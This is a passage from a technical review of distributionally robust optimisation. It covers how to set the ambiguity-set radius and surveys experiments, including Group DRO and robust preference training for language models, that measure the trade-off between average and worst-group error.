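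This reply justifies the confidence level but not the size of the ball. For a fixed portfolio, the one-sided rule gives a KL radius of 1.35/50 = 0.027, whereas a ball that contains the true distribution needs a radius of about 0.66. By the same square-root approximation, the smaller radius would reduce β from 58 to about 12. Most of the excess therefore comes from requiring the ball to contain the true distribution, although 12 is still well above the bootstrap range. Neither radius provides a guarantee if the market changes after the 50 months.

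### Every subpopulation above a given size

Some modellers want protection for every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the training distribution, whether or not anyone has identified it. An example can be at most 1/α times as common in such a subpopulation as in the whole, so 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α. This implies w² ≤ w/α. The mean weight is 1, so the mean of w² is at most 1/α, and the Pearson divergence, which is the mean of w² minus 1, satisfies

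D ≤ 1/α − 1 = (1 − α)/α

A subpopulation reaches this value when its members all have weight 1/α and everything else has weight zero, so no smaller radius is enough. For a share of 10%, the radius is 9.

This is more than 3,000 times the confidence radius of 0.0027. The radii are easier to compare as changes in a known group's share of the data. Raising that share from a to b, while the rest of the data keep their relative proportions, takes a Pearson divergence of (b − a)²/(a(1 − a)). The table applies this formula to a group with a 10% share, using n = 1,000 for the first three rows.

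| Requirement | δ | √δ | Largest possible share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound for one fixed model | 0.0027 | 0.05 | 11.6% |
| Bound for 1,000 models | 0.015 | 0.12 | 13.7% |
| Ball contains the true distribution, 100 categories | 0.123 | 0.35 | 20.5% |
| All subpopulations of at least 50% | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| All subpopulations of at least 10% | 9 | 3 | 100% |

The same formula gives the radius for a modeller who can name the largest share that a known group is likely to reach.

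At a radius of 9, the simple split usually fails, because it is exact only if the average loss is within a third of a standard deviation of the smallest loss. With the 0-1 loss over examples, this requires an error rate of at most 10%.

Even where the split holds, the ball includes much more than the subpopulations that motivated it. At a radius of 9, the adversary can raise a group's share from 1% to 31%, although that group can make up at most 10% of any subpopulation containing a tenth of the data. For a classifier with a 5% error rate, the worst-case risk over the ball is 70%, while the error rate on the worst tenth of the examples, which contains all the errors, is 50%. Capping the weights at 1/α avoids this excess. Duchi and Namkoong show that the cap describes exactly the subpopulations with a share of at least α, and that the worst-case risk is then the CVaR, which for α = 0.1 is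 the average loss over the worst tenth.

*Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) gives a larger radius, (1/α − 1)², taken from earlier work on fairness without group labels. For a share of 10%, this radius is 81, nine times what is necessary. The ball then includes every subpopulation with a share of at least 1.2%, and the worst-case risk of the classifier in the example rises to 1. The paper's own fairness criterion uses the worst share α of the examples, which bounds the worst group's risk more tightly than the ball does.

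According to *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), the ball's bound on group risks is tighter when losses vary much more between groups than within them. The 0-1 loss often does not meet this condition. For classifier A, only 12% of the variance in this loss is between groups.

Duchi and Namkoong consider how to choose f and the radius an open question, and suggest two heuristics that use held-out data. One is to sort the training examples by outcome into five equal groups, hold out a fifth of each, and choose the settings with the lowest loss on the worst of the five held-out sets. The other is to tune on a small extra data set from a subpopulation known to do worse than average. In their simulations, both heuristics performed well on the worst subpopulation but moderately reduced average performance.

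### The largest radius that meets a target

A modeller may know how much loss is acceptable without knowing how much shift to expect. In the satisficing approach, which Gotoh and colleagues attribute to Brown, De Giorgi and Sim, the modeller sets a target loss T and finds the decision that keeps the worst-case loss at or below T for the largest possible radius.

Where the split is exact, a model meets the target as long as R + √δ σ ≤ T, so the largest radius it tolerates is

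δ = ((T − R)/σ)²

If only the group shares can change and the target is 0.15, classifier A meets the target up to a radius of 0.18 and classifier B up to 1.25, so the modeller picks B. In the worst mix at these radii, the third group's share is 22% for A and 41% for B. A stricter target of 0.118 reverses the choice, because A meets it up to a radius of 0.015 and B only up to 0.004. A stricter target leaves less margin for a model that gives up average accuracy to reduce sensitivity. No model here can meet a target below 0.105.

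The chosen model also minimises the worst-case risk at the largest radius where it meets the target T, since a model with a lower worst-case risk there would meet the target at a larger radius. Setting a target is therefore another way of choosing a point on the frontier. To find the radius, the modeller trains at a trial value, compares the lowest worst-case risk with T, and increases the radius if the risk is below T or decreases it if the risk is above. This search works because the lowest worst-case risk never falls as the radius grows.

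Gotoh and colleagues describe satisficing as an in-sample approach. Using training data alone is a serious weakness for flexible models, because a network that fits every training example has zero worst-case training risk and so meets any positive target at every radius. Estimating R and σ from held-out data avoids this problem. The modeller still has to judge whether the tolerated radius is large enough for the shifts that might occur.

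### A bound that holds on validation batches

The worst-case risk can also serve as a certificate, a claimed upper bound on the actual loss. In *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026) choose the radius by testing this bound on validation data. They use Wasserstein balls, but the rule works equally well with an f-divergence ball.

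In their simulations, a buyer orders stock before learning the demand, at a cost of 1 per unit ordered and 20 per unit of shortage. For each candidate radius, they compute the robust order and its worst-case expected loss. They then divide 500 validation outcomes into 50 batches of ten and count a batch as covered if its mean loss is no higher than that worst-case expected loss. They choose the smallest radius that covers at least 90% of the batches. If no candidate does, they double the largest one until it does.

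The result depends heavily on the size of the batches. Suppose that training data are plentiful and the validation data come from the same distribution. The mean loss of a batch of q examples has a standard deviation of σ/√q, so with a Pearson ball, 90% coverage requires √δ = 1.28/√q, or

δ = 1.64/q

This is about 0.16 for batches of ten and 0.016 for batches of 100, regardless of the size of the training sample. The rule therefore suits a modeller who is accountable for the loss on the next q cases rather than the long-run average. Zhou and colleagues warn that covering a batch average is not the same as covering the population mean or containing the whole distribution.

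Fifty batches also give only a rough estimate of coverage, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points when coverage is 90%. Choosing the smallest radius that passes makes it more likely that the true coverage is below the target, so Zhou and colleagues check the result on another 50 batches.

The chosen radius accounts for a change of population only if the validation batches reflect that change. In one simulation, the validation outcomes come from a shifted population, so the radius has to allow for the shift. In a study of power outages in Indianapolis, the rule uses losses averaged by substation and month over the preceding 12 months. Such batches can reveal differences between places and times that random folds would average out. Zhou and colleagues apply the rule to every method in their comparison that has a radius, so their experiments do not show whether the rule gives better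 radii than a confidence level or cross-validation would.

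## What experiments show about the trade-off

The formula R + √δ σ is a theorem when its conditions hold, so it does not need experimental confirmation. Experiments can measure how much average accuracy real models lose for a given fall in sensitivity, and whether gains in the surrogate loss carry over to error rates on new data.

### Group-level training at a single radius

Hu and colleagues ran the first test of the group version on eight data sets: six from the UCI repository, the MNIST handwritten digits and the 20newsgroups collection of messages. They compared linear classifiers from ordinary training, robust training over single examples and robust training over groups. They set the radius to 0.5 for both training and evaluation, and averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test data. The table gives test error rates in per cent for five of the eight data sets,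 with a KL ball and with class labels as the groups. "Worst" is the group-level worst-case error. The Pearson ball gave similar results.

| Data set | Average, ordinary | Average, examples | Average, groups | Worst, ordinary | Worst, examples | Worst, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
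| phishing | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

At a KL radius of 0.5, √(2δ) equals 1, so to leading order the sensitivity is the worst-case error minus the average error. On the adult data, group-level training cut this difference from 15.1 points to 0.4 and raised the average error by 3.4 points, a rate of 0.23 points of average error per point of sensitivity. The rate on the blood data was similar, at 0.30, but the changes were much larger. Average error rose by 11 points, which many users would not accept even though the worst-case error fell by almost 26 points.

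On satimage, average error rose by 7.0 points and sensitivity fell by 6.9. That is a rate of about 1, the break-even rate at this radius, so the worst case did not improve. The optimiser does not seem to have caused this, because when Hu and colleagues evaluated the models with cross-entropy, each training method had the lowest value of the quantity it had minimised. The gain disappeared only when they counted errors. On phishing, there was no trade-off because both average error and sensitivity improved, although the average improved by only 0.1 points, half its standard deviation across splits.

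Hu and colleagues also merged the classes of four data sets into broader ones and used the original classes as hidden groups. Group-level training lowered the worst-case error on all four, by 2.7 to 11.6 points, but raised the average error by 4.0 to 16.7 points. The average error rose most on the letter data, from 17.5% to 34.2%, while the worst-case error fell from 52.1% to 43.0%.

Robust training over single examples had a higher average error than ordinary training in all 12 comparisons and a higher group-level worst case in nine. It lowered the worst case only on the blood dataset, where its results varied widely between splits, and on the letter dataset.

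These experiments test the trade-off at only one point on the frontier. They don't show how to choose δ, because Hu and colleagues cross-validated only the strength of the regularisation penalty. Hu and colleagues also evaluated the models on reweighted test data at the radius used in training, which suits the group-level method. They did not compare against the simplest alternative, ordinary training with equal total weight on each class, which also tends to reduce errors on rare classes.

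### Rare classes as the radius grows

Duchi and Namkoong earlier varied the radius over several orders of magnitude, using a ball over single examples. Their HIV data contain 6,590 proteins, of which the virus cuts 1,360. They trained linear classifiers with the logistic loss on nine tenths of the data, capping the sum of the absolute parameter values at 100, and repeated this for 50 random splits. The table gives their test results, with ρ converted to the Pearson radius.

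| ρ | δ | Average logistic loss | Error, all (%) | Error, rare class (%) | Error, common class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.171 | 6.39 | 18.79 | 3.17 |
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.176 | 5.92 | 17.04 | 3.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.194 | 5.92 | 16.33 | 3.20 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 0.303 | 5.67 | 14.65 | 3.32 |

At the largest radius shown, the rare class gained 4.1 points and the common class lost 0.15. When the two classes are treated as the groups, sensitivity fell from 6.3 to 4.6 points, and average error also fell.

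The exchange argument rules out such a double gain only for the loss that training minimises, on the training data. The trade-off appeared there as expected, with the average logistic loss rising from 0.159 to 0.283, but the training error rate fell from 5.52% to 2.39%. Duchi and Namkoong say they cannot explain this. Hu and colleagues' later result on steeper losses suggests that the steeper loss may have reduced the number of errors on these data by giving them more weight.

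The advantage of robust training also depended on the baseline. With the cap at 100, robust training did better than ordinary training with only a cap, except when the ordinary model's cap was much looser. Part of the gain may therefore have come from compensating for a cap that was too tight.

Their second data set is much larger: 804,414 Reuters news articles, which came with labels for four topics, sometimes several per article. They trained on a tenth of the articles at a time and tested on the rest. Economics is the rarest topic, with 15% of the articles. From the published precision and recall, one can work out the errors per 1,000 economics articles:

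| ρ | δ | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Missed articles | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67.6 | 89.0 | 324 | 84 | 408 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 70.4 | 87.8 | 296 | 98 | 394 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 72.4 | 87.6 | 276 | 103 | 379 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 76.8 | 86.6 | 232 | 119 | 351 |
| 1,000,000 | 25 | 79.7 | 74.8 | 203 | 269 | 471 |

At radii up to 2.5, the classifier gained more correctly identified economics articles than false alarms. At a radius of 25, false alarms more than doubled and the overall result was worse than with ordinary training. For the more common topics, a radius of 2.5 raised recall by 1.7 to 2.7 points and barely changed precision.

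Sampling error cannot explain these gains, even though Duchi and Namkoong designed the shrinking ball to protect against it. The ordinary model's recall on economics was 67.5% on the training articles and 67.6% on the test articles, so it was not overfitting. As in the HIV experiment, the average logistic loss rose while classification improved.

A simulation in the same paper tests protection against sampling error. The loss has 50 parameters, and its random part vanishes at the best parameter values, so the model with the lowest average risk is also the least sensitive, and there is no trade-off between the two. With noise of size 1, robust training reduced the average excess risk from 0.042 to 0.0076 with 100 observations, and from 0.0042 to practically zero with 1,000. Duchi and Namkoong describe the setting as favourable to their method.

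### Fixed radii and hidden subpopulations

In their later paper, Duchi and Namkoong keep the radius fixed and test on data that differ from the training data. In one simulation, they train a classifier on 100 points with 10% of the labels flipped, then rotate the true boundary between the classes. Ordinary training had the lowest average loss without rotation, but the order reversed as the rotation grew. The method with the largest ambiguity set performed best under large rotations.

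In this simulation, a rotation by angle s reverses the usual label for a share s/π of the inputs, and the Pearson divergence is 7.11 × s/π. The chi-square version of the method used a Pearson radius of 1, so the test distribution leaves the ball when the rotation exceeds about 25 degrees. The worst-case bound therefore does not guarantee the benefit seen at larger angles.

A test on real images replaced between 0 and 10% of 60,000 handwritten training digits with typewritten ones, without marking which were which. The classifiers were linear and were trained on features from a neural network. Ordinary and robust training used the same limit on parameter size, which was chosen by cross-validation for ordinary training. The table compares error rates on typewritten digits, in per cent. The robust model has ρ = 50, a Pearson radius of 100, which covers every subpopulation with a share of about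 1% or more.

| Typewritten share of training data | All digits, ordinary | All digits, robust | Digit 9, ordinary | Digit 9, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35 | 16.78 | 30.12 | 25.98 |
| 0.1% | 12.14 | 10.40 | 21.95 | 17.03 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 | 10.73 | 5.81 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.59 |

Robust training reduced errors on typewritten digits by 71% when they made up a tenth of the training data, but by only 3% when the training data had none. Reweighting handwritten digits cannot produce a typewritten one, so the small gain in the first row is a side effect, and on the digit 6 the robust model had a higher error rate (38.4% against 35.6%). On handwritten digits, where errors stayed below 1%, robust training lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

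In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) repeated this experiment with 600 typewritten digits and a tuned regularisation penalty for the ordinary model. They tuned the robust methods to do well on the worst subgroup. The loss on that subgroup fell by 17.5% to 27% with a negligible change in the average loss, but its accuracy improved only slightly. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy on the ten worst classes rose by about 4 percentage points and average accuracy fell by about 1 point. The loss on those ten classes fell by up to 10%, but the average loss rose by up to the same percentage.

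Levy and colleagues conclude that the benefits appear mainly in continuous measures such as the logarithmic loss, and less in the 0-1 loss. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' theorems. The ImageNet figures are also evidence that a robust method can improve accuracy on the worst classes even when its training doesn't specify that it will be evaluated by class, although the improvement at this scale was modest.

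In a regression experiment, Duchi and Namkoong predicted rates of violent crime in 2,118 communities from 122 attributes. They used the absolute error as the loss in both training and testing, so the two losses matched. Over 50 random splits, a larger radius slowly raised the median error and lowered the largest error. Ordinary models with standard penalties had similar or slightly lower median errors but much larger errors in the tail.

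Their last experiment classifies photographs of 120 dog breeds, with 100 training images per breed, and counts a prediction as correct if the true breed is among the top five guesses. Robust training raised accuracy on the hardest breed from 3% to 17%, and overall accuracy from 28% to 38%. Duchi and Namkoong find it hard to draw conclusions from this result because the average improved so much, and they suspect a regularising effect. Another possible cause is class imbalance, since each breed had its own classifier, trained on 100 positive and 11,900 negative images. Giving the positive and negative images equal total weight might have helped as much, but the experiment did not test this.

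### Deep networks against simpler baselines

Most work on deep networks uses Group DRO, which has no radius to choose. Gourabathina and colleagues compare it with ordinary training, with group labels available for tuning both. On hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 72.1% to 76.2% and lowered average accuracy from 80.0% to 79.3%. On another benchmark in the same table, Group DRO lowered both, from 93.3% to 90.8% for the worst group and from 95.1% to 94.0% on average.

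Careful tuning of the baseline can remove the benefit. *Contextures* cites a large empirical study in which reweighting did no better than ordinary training on most real data sets. The study's explanation was that earlier papers had not tuned the baseline enough. Published comparisons can also include methods tuned with different amounts of effort. Garg and colleagues, for instance, took all their Group DRO figures from earlier papers instead of retraining the method.

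When the groups are known, training with fixed weights is another strong alternative. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) compares ordinary training, reweighted training and Group DRO for detecting toxic comments. It measures how reliably a model ranks harmless comments that mention a particular identity below toxic comments that mention none. Reweighting and Group DRO both improved on ordinary training for all eight identities, and reweighting did better than Group DRO on seven. Both were worse than ordinary training at the reverse task of ranking toxic comments that mention an identity above harmless comments that mention none.

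Group DRO removed the differences between identities in calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, while reweighting roughly tripled some of those differences. But Group DRO did this by making the probabilities poorly calibrated for everyone. The calibration error on background comments was 0.010 with ordinary training, 0.025 with reweighting and 0.118 with Group DRO. Someone who looked only at sensitivity, here the differences between identities, would rate Group DRO the best of the three and miss its poor average calibration.

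Average accuracy alone can mislead just as badly. In *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), reweighting changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points for every classifier and condition tested. Yet when a minority group had the higher baseline, the share of its positive cases that the classifier missed rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points. In one condition, a decision tree had almost no gap between the groups before reweighting and a gap of 4.3 points afterwards.

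Group DRO does better against some other corrections. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares it with retraining only the last layer of a network, mostly on training sets of 800 images. Group DRO usually corrected the model more strongly but took longer to converge. Its effect on majority-group accuracy differed between two versions of an artificial data set. On one, ordinary training misclassified nearly all of the minority group, while group DRO got about half of it right but lost some accuracy on the majority groups. On the other, group DRO greatly improved accuracy on the minority group, and the majority groups kept their high accuracy.

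A lower group loss may not improve the final measure. *STaR-DRO* (2026) studies structured prediction, in this case assigning codes and sub-codes, and scores it by F1, which combines precision and recall. Standard robust training lowered the average group loss relative to ordinary fine-tuning but reduced F1 by 2.11 points for codes and 1.35 for sub-codes. A modified method with a different, more stable weighting rule gained 1.13 points on both. The paper concludes that the form of the reweighting determines whether a more even loss leads to better predictions.

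### Language models

*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists uses of group weights in developing language models, including preference training, distillation and the choice of pretraining data. One such use, DoReMi, runs Group DRO on a small model and uses the resulting weights to set the data mix for a larger one.

Noise in the group losses is a problem here too. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a model on mathematics problems, with an adversary that gives more weight to the groups of problems on which the model does worst. In a small study on the MATH benchmark, a model trained with the standard method solved 33.9% of the problems in the worst group at the first attempt. A basic version of Group DRO raised this to 37.7%, but its adversary concentrated on about 12 groups.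 Averaging the losses over time and correcting for bias kept about 24 groups active and raised the figure to 39.6%. The study measured the benefit to the worst group and the stability of the weights, but not any loss of average accuracy.

Several recent methods apply ambiguity sets to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to raise the probability of the preferred one. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) puts a KL ball around the whole preference distribution. In practice it weights each pair in proportion to exp(loss/τ), so 1/τ serves as the penalty parameter β and the radius is implicit.

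Its clearest test of the trade-off uses GPT-2, with training preferences that mix two objectives, fear and anger, and emphasise fear. Ordinary DPO did best when the test mix was close to the training mix and got worse as the test mix moved towards anger, while the robust version stayed stable.

The paper's larger experiments fine-tune Llama models and score them on six benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, τ = 0.01 raised the mean score from 0.37 to 0.42. Instruction following improved from 0.62 to 0.75 and mathematics from 0.03 to 0.22, but multistep reasoning fell from 0.44 to 0.36. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the paper compares robust training with DPO stopped at its best point. At τ = 0.05 the mean rose by only 0.01, and the whole gain came from instruction following, since the early-stopped model was slightly ahead on the other five benchmarks taken together.

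These scores measure transfer to other tasks, not average risk on the training preferences or worst-case risk over the ball, so we cannot use them to tell how much average risk rises for a given reduction in worst-case risk. The values of τ are also extreme. At τ = 0.005, the smallest in the experiments, a pair whose loss is 0.05 higher than another pair's gets about 22,000 times as much weight. Once losses spread out during training, the method therefore trains almost entirely on the highest-loss pair in each batch, and a mislabelled pair could dominate.

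Other versions restrict what the adversary may change. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) leaves the prompts and responses alone and puts a chi-squared ball around the probability that people prefer one response to the other. It argues that more data will reduce uncertainty about prompts but not the noise in human preferences. Because each preference has only two outcomes, the split applies to every pair separately. If the probability is v and the losses under the two outcomes are ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the worst case with a Pearson radius δ is

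v ℓ₁ + (1 − v) ℓ₂ + √δ · √(v(1 − v)) · |ℓ₁ − ℓ₂|

until one outcome has no probability left. At v = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the adversary can lower the probability to 0.805. At v = 1 it can change nothing, so the method needs graded preferences and gives no protection against a wrong label recorded with certainty.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) lets only the distribution of prompts change, within a total variation ball. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine shifts in group shares, prompts and preferences, each with its own radius. They also use total variation for the group shares, so the group-level sensitivity depends only on the largest and smallest group losses. Their reported results match or exceed those of ordinary and robust DPO under several kinds of shift, but the user must choose three radii.

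Fixing the penalty instead of the radius can change the result. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) trains Mistral-7B against adversarial inputs, with a KL ball over the examples in each batch. It compares a constant multiplier on the divergence with one the model learns and one an optimiser recomputes at every step to match the radius. The paper finds that robust weighting helps if its strength adapts during training. This fits the earlier observation that a constant penalty allows a different radius for each model, and so for each stage of training.

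The centre of the ball also matters. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) penalises the KL divergence of the group weights from equal shares, whatever the groups' shares in the training data. The first term of the split is therefore the unweighted mean of the group losses, and a very strong penalty reduces the method to minimising that mean. Comparing the method with ordinary training mixes the effect of the new centre with the effect of robustness. Comparing it with a model trained with equal group weights and no adversary would separate the two.

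Measuring the trade-off also becomes harder as the radius grows. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) keeps the trained models fixed and changes only the radius used to evaluate them. The average gap between worst-case risk on training and validation data increased with the radius. Where the split is exact, that gap equals the gap in average risk plus √δ times the gap in sensitivity. An error in the estimated sensitivity therefore adds ten times as much error to the estimated worst-case risk at δ = 1 as at δ = 0.01, and a validation set large enough to compare models at the smaller radius may be far too small at the larger one.
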